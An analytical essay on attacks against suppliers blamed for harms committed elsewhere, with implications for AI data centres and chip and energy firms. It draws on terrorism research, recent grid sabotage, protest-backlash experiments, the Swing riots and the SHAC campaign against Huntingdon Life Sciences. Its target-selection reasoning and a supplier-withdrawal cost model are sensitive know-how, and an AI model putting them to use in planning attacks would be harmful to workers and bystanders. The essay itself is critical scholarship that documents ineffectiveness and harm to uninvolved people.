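# Attacks on suppliers for harms committed elsewhere, and what they mean for AI cloud, chip and energy companies

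## What does it mean to attack a facility for a harm committed elsewhere?

Complicity-based infrastructure targeting is an attack on a facility that, in the attackers' view, helps someone else commit a harm in another place. The factory, depot or data centre may do nothing objectionable locally. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage proposed the term in *Beyond Misuse*, published in the April 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point. He applied it to sites chosen as "nodes in a supply chain that enables harm committed elsewhere", and distinguished it from direct targeting, in which attackers strike the place where the harm happens.

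Veilleux-Lepage drew the idea from two cases. In 1982 the Squamish Five, a Canadian militant group, bombed a Litton Industries plant that made guidance components for cruise missiles. More recently Palestine Action, a British direct-action network that the government banned as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, targeted factories of the arms maker Elbit Systems and aircraft at a Royal Air Force base over the war in Gaza. He extends the idea to AI in a single sentence. If people come to see the infrastructure of military AI contractors as complicit in AI-enabled warfare, he writes, the contractors' own facilities, the cloud providers that serve military AI, and data centres housing models with both civilian and military uses could become targets.

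The condition in that sentence concerns what potential attackers believe, not what a given server does. Veilleux-Lepage calls the transfer from arms to AI direct, but that seems hasty, because a missile component has one use, while a data centre may serve a defence ministry, a hospital and a film studio at the same time.

He acknowledges that the article offers a theoretical framework, built from historical analogies, comparisons with other protest movements and a few early AI cases. He doesn't test a hypothesis against a representative dataset or forecast how often such violence will occur, or when. His cases come mostly from North America, Britain and Western Europe. He also concedes that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties and harms he describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on a grievance about AI when he wrote. So the category is a way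 of sorting attacks, and the article doesn't establish whether many real attacks belong in it.

### Four reasons for choosing a target

Suppose a factory makes a small motor for a missile, and a foreign army fires the missile in a distant war. At least four different people might want to wreck the factory.

Suppose four people each have a reason to attack a factory whose motors are used in missiles. The first lives downstream, and the factory's waste has made her ill. Her attack would be direct targeting, because the factory is the site of the harm. The second opposes the war and attacks because the motors end up in the missiles. This is complicity-based targeting, and the factory is an enabling facility, meaning a site whose goods or services help someone else to cause the harm. The third is an agent of the army the missiles are fired at, who may blame nobody at the plant but wants the missiles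 to run short. This is functional targeting, which picks a facility because a larger system depends on it. The fourth chooses the factory because half the country associates its owner's famous name with militarism, and expects the evening news to cover the fire. This is symbolic targeting, the choice of a site for what it stands for to an audience.

All four attackers would leave the same burnt building, but they differ in what else they would have targeted, what they would call success and what would have made them lose interest.

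| Reason | Site the attacker looks for | What counts as success | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Any works that pollutes in the same way, whatever it makes | The pollution stops | Cleaner production; losing the missile contract changes nothing |
| Complicity | A works with the missile contract, however small or obscure | The firm drops the contract, or fewer missiles reach the war | The end of the contract |
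| Functional | The works that the missile programme can least do without | Missile production slows or stops | A second supplier that can take over quickly |
| Symbolic | The site that the audience recognises, perhaps a head office that makes nothing | Attention and a public reaction, even if the damage is slight | The site's loss of its public meaning |

Complicity and function are the easiest pair to confuse, because both attackers talk about supply chains. If twenty firms make the motor, the functional attacker has little reason to strike any one of them, since the army will buy from the other nineteen, but the attacker who reasons from complicity regards all twenty as guilty and could choose any of them. An attacker can hold a firm guilty without having thought much about whether striking it would help the victims of the war.

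Symbolic attackers need not blame the target for any particular act. In the doctoral thesis *The factors which influence the selection of physical targets by terrorist groups*, Drake (1996) gives the example of Lord Mountbatten, the retired British admiral whom the Provisional IRA killed in 1979. A member of the group's ruling council said afterwards that it had felt no personal hatred for Mountbatten and had aimed at the society and the military machine he symbolised. Drake also shows how much an attack's success depends on the purpose it is judged against. The Palestinian group that seized Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics wanted, among other things, the release of about 200 prisoners. All the hostages and several of the attackers died. Drake still counts the operation a symbolic success because it forced the Palestinian question onto the international agenda.

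Drake's own typology uses a different set of four classes: symbolic, functional, logistical (attacked for money, papers, weapons or hostages to trade) and expressive (attacked out of anger or revenge). He uses "functional" more narrowly than it is used above, for a target whose removal protects the group itself, such as a detective on its trail or a forensic laboratory.

Complicity is not on Drake's list. His classes describe what attackers hope to gain, whereas complicity is an accusation, which he deals with at an earlier stage of his account. A group's ideology first determines whom it considers legitimate to attack. Its strategy then determines which of those targets would be useful to attack, and its capabilities and the targets' protection narrow the choice further. On this account, a charge of complicity mainly makes suppliers permissible targets. Something else usually has to explain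 why the group chose one supplier over another.

### Why real attacks mix the reasons

That division of labour is one explanation for why actual cases don't fit neatly into one category. An attacker can believe a company is guilty, know that its plant is hard to replace and want the publicity, all at the same time. Drake says that his own classes overlap. Ackerman, Abhayaratne and colleagues (2007) reached a similar view in *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical Infrastructure*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that drew on case studies and a catalogue of 1,874 incidents between 1933 and 2004. They concluded that terrorists generally have several motives, and that disrupting a vital service may matter less to them than frightening or killing people. When they included minor attacks, those on embassies and consulates made up nearly half of the total. Embassies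 count as infrastructure only under a broad definition, and few people attack them to disrupt a vital service.

There is some reason to doubt functional explanations in particular. Riedman argues in *The Cold War on Terrorism* that picking targets by tracing how infrastructure systems depend on one another fits neither the capabilities of terrorist groups nor their past choices. His argument concerns campaigns to cripple a whole country, so it does not rule out a group that wants to stop one company's production line. But it is a reason not to infer from the size of a blackout that the attackers had mapped the system and meant to produce exactly that result.

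Ease of access also matters. Ackerman and colleagues found that, other things being equal, groups prefer the less protected of two targets. Attackers may therefore choose a site mainly because they can get to it, and come up with a moral justification later.

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes two French attacks that show the mixture. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists cut the electricity to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses. Their purported targets were a microelectronic components company and a semiconductor company, which they accused of contributing to systems of enslavement and policing. They accused the companies of complicity, but they struck a service on which many bystanders also depended. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, therefore classifies the case as an attack on critical infrastructure. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, saboteurs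 left about 160,000 homes without power. Blacking out a film festival is highly symbolic, but the statement claiming the attack also named important technology factories in the area as a target.

The same facility can be classified differently depending on the harm the attacker has in mind. A data centre is a direct target for a neighbour angry about its water use, but an enabling facility for an opponent of a war in which an army uses its computing. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported in September that vandals had left graffiti in a laboratory urging people to "burn the data centers". This episode can be explained without a theory about suppliers, since the vandals may have feared AI itself and seen the laboratory as a place where the harm begins or as a symbol of it.

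### What a claim of responsibility can prove

Much of the evidence about attackers' reasons comes from claims of responsibility, in which a group says that it carried out an attack and explains why. Drake doubted that these claims could always be trusted. Groups want to present their actions in the best light, and leaders sometimes use a claim to make an attack they regret seem acceptable. Accusing a firm of complicity works well for this, because it lets the group present damage to a private firm as the defence of distant victims. A claim is therefore good evidence of how a group wants to justify an attack, but weaker evidence of its motive.

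Accounts of the attack that caused the Berlin blackout of January 2026 describe its aim differently, and each would put the attack in a slightly different class. The attack cut off power to around 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, according to grid operator figures in Computer Weekly, and a far-left network called the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed it. DW (2026) reported the declared target as "the fossil fuel economy". OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, summarised the motive as a blow against capitalism and pollution, while Lubrano's account adds the electricity demand of AI data centres.

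According to OSW, the German authorities confirmed that the statement was authentic. Yeni Şafak's *Berlin power grid attack* (2026), published a day before OSW's analysis, reported that conflicting statements had complicated the inquiry, which had made no significant progress in identifying the perpetrators. Authenticating the statement links it to a group but cannot establish why the people who lit the fire chose that spot. Most of those who lost electricity were ordinary households with no special role in fossil fuels or AI.

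Claimed attacks are also a skewed sample of all attacks. Mahmut Cengiz's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) found that perpetrators claimed only between 8 and 13 percent of terrorist attacks worldwide in each year from 2018 to 2022. Between 2021 and 2024, anarchists claimed 77.1 percent of their attacks and right-wing extremists 11.1 percent. Reasons collected from communiqués will therefore come disproportionately from anarchists, and Lubrano notes that the idea of technology serving the state and its "techno-elites" recurs in anarchist circles. Complicity may look like a more common reason for attacks than it is, because the attackers who believe in it are more likely to publish their reasons.

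Some claims are false. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014) summarises research by Joseph Young and colleagues on how groups lie about responsibility. They take credit for other people's attacks, stage attacks in a rival's name, blame a rival for an attack they did not carry out themselves, or commit an attack and keep silent.

A better test is to compare the attackers' statement with their conduct. If they passed over a famous head office and an easier target nearby to reach an obscure firm with the relevant contract, the charge of complicity probably guided them. If they left the firm alone once it gave up the contract, the case is stronger still. Testimony in court can also help, as can private messages, since they are not written for the public. Even an insincere claim matters, because naming a type of supplier as guilty may widen the range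 of targets that sympathisers consider legitimate.

### The boundary with lawful pressure

People who would never damage anything make the same accusation against suppliers. Customers boycott the motor factory's other products, a pension fund divests by selling its shares, dockers strike rather than load the crates, and lawyers for the war's victims sue the company. Like the arsonist, they may all believe that the supplier shares responsibility for the harm the missile causes. But they try to change the decision of an owner, a customer or a court without injuring or threatening anyone or destroying anything. The term "complicity-based targeting" refers only to attacks, so it does not cover them.

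A non-violent action can break the law without being an attack on the facility. Some countries forbid strikes aimed at an employer's business partners, and a peaceful sit-in at a factory gate may be trespass.

Governments have sometimes described nonviolent pressure as terrorism. In 1991 the Israeli foreign minister, David Levy, called the Arab states' trade boycott of Israel "economic terrorism", which Drake cites as a misuse of the word. Lawful and violent campaigns can also be confused when they target the same company at the same time. In spring 2025 the Tesla Takedown movement protested against Elon Musk's work for the US government while anarchists, answering a call on their own blogs, attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities. Lubrano says the overlap blurred the line between the two, but argues that officials should still distinguish them, because treating critics of technology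 as extremists would confirm violent groups' story of surveillance and oppression. Veilleux-Lepage warns of the same effect.

A single event can involve both suspected crime and political protest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, Dutch police seized break-in tools and suspected stolen goods in connection with a protest at which a coalition demanded a halt to the expansion of AI data centres. That demand is an ordinary political one, whatever the police can prove about individuals there.

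## How is harming a supplier supposed to stop the harm?

Attackers and the analysts who study them describe four ways that an attack on a supplier, such as a fire at a motor factory, might indirectly protect people in a distant war. The attack might interrupt supply, push the supplier to drop the customer, frighten other firms away from the same business, or draw public attention to the link between the product and the harm. One attack can aim at all four, but each depends on different facts and can fail independently of the others.

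### What each route requires

Interrupting supply is the most direct route. The attackers have to stop much of the supplier's output, and the customer has to run short before the firm finishes its repairs or a rival fills the order. This fails if the customer has a stockpile of motors or its missiles can use a different motor. Even a real shortage may only postpone the harm, if the army fires in June the missiles it could not fire in March.

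Making the supplier withdraw takes much less physical damage. The supplier must be free to end the contract, decide that the customer isn't worth the trouble, and believe that the attackers will leave it alone afterwards. In *Best-laid plans*, a mid-2000s article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Mark Stollery described how animal rights extremists used this method, known as "indirect targeting". They threatened the shareholders, insurers, bankers and subcontractors of companies involved in animal testing. In one case they threatened a brewery because it supplied a pub where staff from an animal facility occasionally drank. Stollery thought the approach worked because it picked on those least able to defend themselves. Small suppliers, such as a minicab firm, also have little reason to resist for the sake of one customer.

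Investors can be just as nervous. In 2004 a hoax warning reached the shareholders of Montpellier Holdings, which part-owned contractors working on Oxford University's primate laboratory, and the share price fell by a fifth overnight. Stollery worked for a business risk consultancy, which had a commercial interest in companies taking the threat seriously. The fall in the share price also doesn't show that the laboratory lost its supply of concrete.

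Deterrence works on firms that nobody has attacked yet. They have to hear about an attack on another supplier, understand the reason for it, and expect the same treatment if they take the contract. Stollery put the core of British animal rights extremists at 30 to 40 people. A group that small can worry many companies if each thinks it may be next. But as suppliers drop out, the customer can offer better terms to those that remain. Some firms will also be beyond the attackers' reach, and a government can sometimes make the product itself.

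Publicity works only if an audience learns what the supplier does, believes it, and objects to it more than to the damage from the attack. Then someone with power over the contract, such as a minister or a large shareholder, has to act on that objection.

### A supplier can leave while the harm barely changes

Campaigners may treat a supplier's departure as a victory in itself. A simple model separates the departure from its effect on the harm. The supplier leaves when

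*expected loss from attacks + added security costs + added insurance costs > profit from the customer.*

The expected loss is the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by what an attack would cost. Only costs that leaving would remove belong on the left-hand side. If the harm is proportional to the amount of the input that the customer receives, then

*fall in harm = supplier's share of the input × (1 − part that others replace).*

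A hypothetical firm makes a quarter of the motors for the 400 missiles an army fires each year, and earns £2 million a year in profit from the contract. Its managers put the chance of a serious attack at 20 per cent a year and the cost at £6 million, which gives an expected loss of £1.2 million a year. Guards and fences add £0.6 million, and a higher insurance premium adds £0.4 million. The total of £2.2 million exceeds the profit, so the firm gives up the contract.

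The attackers have driven out a supplier with a quarter of the market, but over the following year other makers supply 90 per cent of the missing motors. The harm therefore falls by 0.25 × 0.10, or 2.5 per cent, and the army fires 390 missiles instead of 400.

The second formula accounts for deterrence. If fear kept away enough rivals that the rest replaced only 45 per cent of the motors, the harm would fall by 13.75 per cent, or 55 missiles. So the other firms' responses can matter more than the attacked firm's decision.

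In the model, a cost of £2.2 million would not move a firm that earned £15 million from the same contract, and the firm with the bigger contract will often be harder to replace. The first suppliers to leave are likely to be those for whom the customer is a sideline, like the minicab company, which the customer can usually replace. The exception would be a firm that earns little from the customer but has no ready substitute. The companies that left Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing business, were a test of that possibility.

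Boards don't decide by this sum alone. Some will refuse to give in because they expect that doing so would bring another campaign, and others will leave because their staff are frightened, whatever the accounts show. The second formula doesn't guarantee that harm will fall, either. If the replacement motor is less accurate, each missile may kill more bystanders. The formula also leaves out anyone the attack injures.

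### Why the blame moves to suppliers

Attacking a supplier can achieve little for the effort, but attackers often can't reach the people who ordered the harm. A foreign commander may live thousands of miles away, protected by guards and by sovereign immunity, the legal rule that shields states, and often their officials, from other countries' courts. A supplier's factory is easier to reach because it has a street address. Veilleux-Lepage expects this difference to influence diaspora and solidarity groups who follow a war in real time from abroad.

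Veilleux-Lepage adds a reason specific to AI, which he calls the accountability gap: no identifiable person is answerable for a harm that an AI system helped to cause. He argues that people who find nobody to blame turn to the visible companies and buildings through which the system runs. For example, a benefits office may refuse a claim because of software whose designers made the relevant choices months earlier and knew nothing about the claimant. His main military example is Lavender, an Israeli system. According to reports, it marked about 37,000 Palestinians for killing, an estimated 10 per cent of them were wrongly identified, and a human had about 20 seconds to approve each target. The Israeli military denies that any kill list exists.

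These two explanations fit together less well than Veilleux-Lepage suggests. Somebody authorised the use of Lavender, and he writes that the grievance may come from knowing who authorised it and being unable to reach them. The same grievance could arise over ordinary artillery. The Squamish Five chose a missile-parts factory as their target in 1982, with no AI involved. To show that the accountability gap matters separately, a researcher would have to find that people blame suppliers more when software shaped the decision than when a named officer made it, with the officer equally out of reach in both cases. Naming a responsible official would close the accountability gap, but it would do little for people whose complaint is that no court can try that official.

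When guards make one target too difficult, attackers who still want to act may pick an easier one that fits the same grievance. Researchers call this displacement, and Ackerman and colleagues' finding about less protected targets is consistent with it. Treating suppliers as complicit makes displacement easier because it gives attackers more targets. An attacker who blames only a general may give up once the general has bodyguards, but one who blames everybody who sold the general anything can target a supplier instead.

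But attackers who are displaced from the main opponent and settle for whatever they can reach are unlikely to hit the one supplier that the customer cannot replace. Better security around the main opponent could therefore make attacks on suppliers more common but less effective at reducing the harm.

### Does damage win people over?

Researchers have tested parts of the publicity route in experiments, mostly on climate and animal rights protest. The protests in these studies usually targeted polluters, meat producers or the public's daily routine, so the results may not apply to actions against companies that supply those causing the harm.

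The results most favourable to militants concern the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Each participant read about a campaign group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, and then about a second, peaceful group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars.

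People who had read about the radicals gave the second, peaceful group an average support score of 73.15, compared with 69.31 among those who had read about two peaceful groups. The difference is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. They were also more willing to attend the peaceful group's events or sign its petitions, scoring 53.13 compared with 48.88. The radicals lost support, and support for climate policy did not change. Simpson and colleagues caution that reading about two groups in quick succession may make people more likely to contrast them.

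*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern around a real protest. As people became more aware of a radical group after a highly publicised disruption, their support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose within two weeks. The protest was non-violent, so the study is weak evidence about arson.

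The largest of these experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found the opposite. It tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants learned of a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who learned of the extreme actions supported the activists less, were less willing to join the climate movement and were less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme acts, and the researchers found no gain for a moderate group. One condition involved damage to infrastructure, so this study is closer than most to the attacks discussed here.

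Milder tactics seem to do less harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian psychology students and of a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Activists who blockaded and spray-painted property got less support than those who held placards at a rally, but the researchers found no evidence of damage to the wider movement. *Out of the labs and into the streets* compared a legal march with civil disobedience, using a large representative American sample. Civil disobedience lowered support for the activists, had only a small effect on donations and did not change support for ending new oil and gas drilling, which the activists wanted.

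Disruptive tactics can put off even people who share the cause. In earlier experiments that Stanford Graduate School of Business described, conservatives turned away from anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals turned away from anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 485 participants in Britain and 455 in the United States. In the British experiment, the contrast with radicals helped the moderates, but in the American one it mainly hurt the radicals. Sympathisers in the American experiment also reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics than other people did.

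An attack may even increase public support for the supplier. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, which used an experiment with 800 participants, argues that violence makes a group look unreasonable and raises support for its opponents. The scenario involved clashes with white nationalists, who are very unpopular, so a company whose warehouse was burnt would presumably gain sympathy more easily.

Studies may disagree partly because of timing. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In months with more coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles and left-leaning readers' comments were more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted, while right-leaning readers'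 comments were less favourable. The gains did not appear over longer periods. The researchers suggest that laboratory experiments capture a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, whereas people outside the laboratory have often grown used to the protesters or stopped paying attention.

For publicity to work, people also have to learn what the campaign is demanding. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 people in Britain in July 2023, though the sample was not nationally representative. While 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, only 17 people could describe its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with reasonable accuracy. Even in the *Guardian*, which was not hostile to the group, the number of articles mentioning it that clearly stated the demand fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to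 two of 34 in June 2023.

Press coverage of oil and gas licensing rose along with coverage of the group, so the protests may have helped put the issue on the agenda. But Berglund and colleagues found no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or the licences, and the government cited the protests to justify tougher protest laws. Berglund and colleagues also cite a review by Gunderson and Charles, which argued that property destruction had reduced support for climate policy and enabled repression.

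Just Stop Oil had an advantage because its name states most of its message. When a component maker is attacked, the audience has to make more connections, linking the component to the weapon and the weapon to its victims. After the Berlin blackout, even news organisations and analysts gave differing accounts of the attackers' aim. This evidence suggests that attackers who count on publicity will become better known but less liked, and that peaceful campaigners on the same side may benefit slightly and briefly.

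### When the machine was the harm

Unlike people who attack suppliers, the English farm labourers in the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 directly targeted the threshing machines that were taking over their work, and economic historians have measured what followed. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income when done by hand. Labourers attacked 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830 alone. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

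Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to trace the machines across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a known machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. They used differences in soil to check whether the machines caused the unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so the soil affected how many machines a parish had for reasons unconnected with its politics. The link between machines and riots remained when they used soil to predict where the machines were.

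The 2019 revision of Voth and Caprettini's working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017) estimates the long-run effects of the riots. Between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from a riot, about 32 kilometres, adopted 42 per cent more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where rioting had occurred. It also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the decade after the riots. This fits the historian Eric Hobsbawm's judgement in 1952 that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale".

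There is reason for some caution about the 42 per cent figure. The soil comparison supports the claim that machines caused riots, but the claim that riots slowed later adoption rests on comparing parishes nearer to the riots with those farther away, using statistical controls. The count of machines comes from advertisements, which miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had a published advertisement mentioning one. Farmers near the riots may also have bought machines and kept quiet about it. The abstract of the published 2020 article no longer mentions the slowdown.

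A gap between parishes also doesn't show that England had fewer machines overall, since manufacturers who lost customers near the riots may have sold to farmers elsewhere. That hardly mattered to the labourers. They got poor relief from their home parishes, which discouraged them from moving, so they usually lost their winter wages to a nearby machine. If the local farmer went back to hand threshing, they got their work back even if a farmer three counties away bought the machine. An opponent of a distant war gets no such local benefit, because motors from a factory elsewhere will power the same missiles.

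## Did attacks on its suppliers defeat Huntingdon Life Sciences?

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. In November 1999 three British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), with the stated goal of closing the firm within three years. SHAC put much of its effort into pressing the banks, insurers, customers and contractors that Huntingdon depended on. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that more than 250 companies cut their links with the firm. Huntingdon twice came close to bankruptcy in 2001, but it survived, and SHAC gave up in 2014.

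Huntingdon already had a damaged reputation and weak finances when SHAC began its campaign. In 1997 a television documentary had shown staff abusing animals. Customers cancelled orders, and heavy losses followed until the end of 1998, according to Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* (2004), the 2003 annual report of Huntingdon's later American parent company. New investors rescued Huntingdon in September 1998, and its bankers agreed to keep lending it £24.5 million until 31 August 2000, less than a year after the campaign began.

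### Why the campaign moved away from the laboratory

During the 1990s, British activists closed several small businesses that bred animals for laboratories by concentrating on one at a time, including a cat farm in 1999. Huntingdon was far bigger. Greg Avery, one of SHAC's founders, told an interviewer that the campaign had a hard core of about ten people and Huntingdon was "in the middle of nowhere", so it made more sense to hit the company financially. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* also quotes a spokesman for the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a secret network that shared supporters with SHAC. He said SHAC had borrowed the idea from trade unions' secondary picketing, in which strikers picket firms that do business with their employer.

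SHAC's secondary targets were Huntingdon's business partners, and its tertiary targets were the partners of those partners. A laundry or a stockbroker fits the idea of an enabling facility better than a customer does, because a drug company that orders a test does more than help someone else carry it out.

In March 2000 SHAC wrote to Huntingdon's 1,700 private shareholders in Britain threatening to picket them, and hundreds immediately sold their shares, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling*. Ellefsen and Busher say the campaign shifted more broadly towards secondary and tertiary targets in 2001, when Huntingdon had escaped bankruptcy and campaigners needed a new way to hurt it.

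Better legal protection for the laboratories may also have pushed activists towards other companies. In spring 2003 Huntingdon won a court order that kept protesters away from its laboratories and its employees' homes, and around the same time SHAC began targeting a group of Japanese customers. But Huntingdon's insurance broker and auditor had already left by then, so the order can't explain the whole strategy.

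### What Huntingdon lost, and who stepped in

| Date | What the company lost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Its New York Stock Exchange listing, after its market value fell below the minimum | Over-the-counter trading in the United States |
| January 2001 | Its loan from the Royal Bank of Scotland | A loan from Stephens, an American investment firm |
| Spring 2001 | The market makers that traded its shares in London | A new American parent company, with shares traded there from April 2002 |
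| By July 2001 | Its ordinary commercial bank | An account at the Bank of England |
| January 2002 | Its London listing, as it moved to the American parent | The same American trading |
| December 2002 | Marsh, its insurance broker | Insurance from the British government |
| February 2003 | Deloitte, its auditor | Another auditor, in time for the 2003 accounts |
| September 2005 | A planned return to the New York Stock Exchange | A place on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, in December 2006 |

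The most dangerous loss was the loan from the Royal Bank of Scotland. The bank refused to renew it, and by January 2001 Huntingdon was a couple of days from bankruptcy. The state helped rescue the company. Progress Educational Trust reported that, after the government intervened, the bank agreed to write off £11 million and the financial regulator let the American rescuers stay anonymous.

The second crisis came in July 2001, after NatWest, which the Royal Bank of Scotland owned, stopped acting as the company's bank. A firm can hardly pay wages or collect fees without a bank. The trade department set aside for Huntingdon one of its own accounts at the Bank of England, which normally served only government departments and commercial banks. Huntingdon could then process more than £100 million of receipts and payments a year. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing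 company* called this a bailout, though the account gave the company a way to move its own money. The newspaper reported that the shares rose by nearly 120 per cent on the news.

Insurance followed the same pattern. Insurance Times described concerted intimidation of Marsh, whose British chairman had resigned from the board of the English National Ballet after activists disrupted a performance of *The Nutcracker*. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2002), the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said her department would insure Huntingdon worldwide from its own resources, without commercial insurers or brokers. She argued that damage to such companies would seriously harm British medical research.

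Replacing shareholders took longer. Moran reported that the move to an American parent was meant to give investors more privacy and make the shares easier to trade again. The laboratories stayed where they were. According to the company's accounts, refinancing and the change of parent cost just over $6 million between 2000 and 2002. In 2005, executives had gathered at the New York Stock Exchange to celebrate the company's return when, minutes before trading, the exchange's president told them the listing was postponed. She gave no reason, according to The Scientist's *Animal extremists get company delisted?*. The auditor was easier to replace, and Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon parent escapes penalties* reported that the parent filed its accounts on time.

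These departures largely fit the withdrawal model. A large bank or broker earned little from one mid-sized client and, as a Huntingdon spokesman conceded to IR Impact, had little financial reason to stay once the threats became personal. But losing such a firm put Huntingdon in serious trouble because every other British bank could expect the same treatment, an exception the model allowed for. Huntingdon found substitutes only among American firms, whose executives were harder to reach, and in the government, which wasn't trying to profit from the account.

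Distance from Huntingdon only partly protected its suppliers. In July 2001, activists on Long Island drilled holes in a sailing boat belonging to a Bank of New York executive and set it adrift, but the bank kept handling Huntingdon's American shares.

A supplier could also lose business by leaving, which the simple model leaves out. After HSBC stopped handling Huntingdon's shares, the Association of Medical Research Charities withdrew all its assets from the bank in protest, according to Nature Medicine. The association represented 112 charities that had spent £540 million on research in a year. If more of Huntingdon's allies had done this, some of the banks might have chosen differently.

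### Lawful protest and crime in one campaign

Most actions by SHAC's supporters were not attacks. Between 2000 and 2002 they held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites, each attended by between four and 1,000 people. Police recorded around 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in Britain for 2006. Most were related to SHAC, and police classed a quarter of the total as criminal.

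According to Ellefsen and Busher, the open organisation, SHAC UK, researched companies with links to Huntingdon and published new targets, and supporters then acted on their own. Some wrote letters or demonstrated, while underground cells, many of which identified with the ALF, threatened people, damaged property and set fires. Trials later showed that some members of SHAC UK had taken part in both open and underground activity.

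This makes it hard to say how many of the 250 companies left because of attacks. One former activist told Ellefsen and Busher about a protest by ten people at a London company's champagne reception. A protester kicked over a table, the *Financial Times* printed witnesses' accounts of terror and violence the next day, and the company dropped Huntingdon. He may have embellished the story over the years, but it suggests how the crimes could make people fear a protest that would otherwise have been a nuisance.

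The courts had to decide how far the open campaign was responsible for the crimes. In *Daiichi UK Ltd & Ors v Stop Huntington Animal Cruelty & Ors* (2003), five groups of Japanese-linked companies asked the High Court for protection. SHAC's founders argued that they campaigned lawfully and merely reported what others had done, but Mr Justice Owen thought that reports of crimes, printed without any disclaimer, were intended to encourage more of them. His ruling was interim, and the companies needed only an arguable case, but the founders' lawyer accepted that senior employees had suffered harassment. Owen held that the harassment law protected people, not companies, and granted the employees an injunction with exclusion zones.

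Owen also cited Sunlight, a laundry firm that had given up its Huntingdon contract that September. SHAC announced that it would ask activists to stop targeting the firm immediately. The promise gave other suppliers a reason to give in. The judge saw it as evidence of SHAC's influence over the people carrying out the attacks.

In January 2009 a judge at Winchester Crown Court sentenced seven people, including SHAC's three founders, to between four and 11 years in prison for a blackmail conspiracy that ran from 2001 to 2007. The Independent's *Animal rights activists jailed for blackmail* reported that the conspirators kept up the pressure until a company issued a "capitulation statement" ending its links with Huntingdon. They victimised about 40 companies, causing £12.6 million in damage and extra security costs, not counting lost profits. The judge accepted that their beliefs were genuine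 but called SHAC "a hypocritical scam" that hid its real purpose of terrorising people. In the United States, a jury convicted SHAC's American branch and six individuals in 2006, and the court ordered them to pay Huntingdon's parent company $1 million.

### Harm to people with no part in the testing

The harm to the companies is easier to measure than the harm to individuals. The Japanese companies' case included evidence of hoax bombs, firebombings, assaults on employees, protesters in balaclavas at people's windows, and letters falsely calling directors paedophiles. In other incidents, activists sent hundreds of such letters to neighbours.

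Many of the victims had nothing to do with experiments. The Court of Appeal, in *Gisborne, R v* (2005), described how one activist damaged eight cars at five homes over two nights in July 2004. One victim was a retired grandmother who worked part-time as a telephonist for Yamanouchi, a customer of Huntingdon. She had already been abused over the phone, and she never went back to the job. She wanted to sell her house, and her daughter hesitated to let the grandchildren stay there.

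Two years earlier a court had jailed the same activist over an attack on the home of a 72-year-old man whose only connection with Huntingdon was that his brother was a director. The 2004 attacks also hit a couple with children aged five and seven. The couple did work for the laboratory and had faced four and a half years of harassment, including hoax bombs and a demonstration on their son's first birthday.

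By this stage the accusation of complicity barely limited whom the attackers chose as victims. The telephonist couldn't cancel her employer's contract, and the director's brother had no contract at all. Hurting them made sense only as a way to frighten other people, which is a much weaker justification for an attack than the claim that the victim is helping to cause harm.

### What limited the violence

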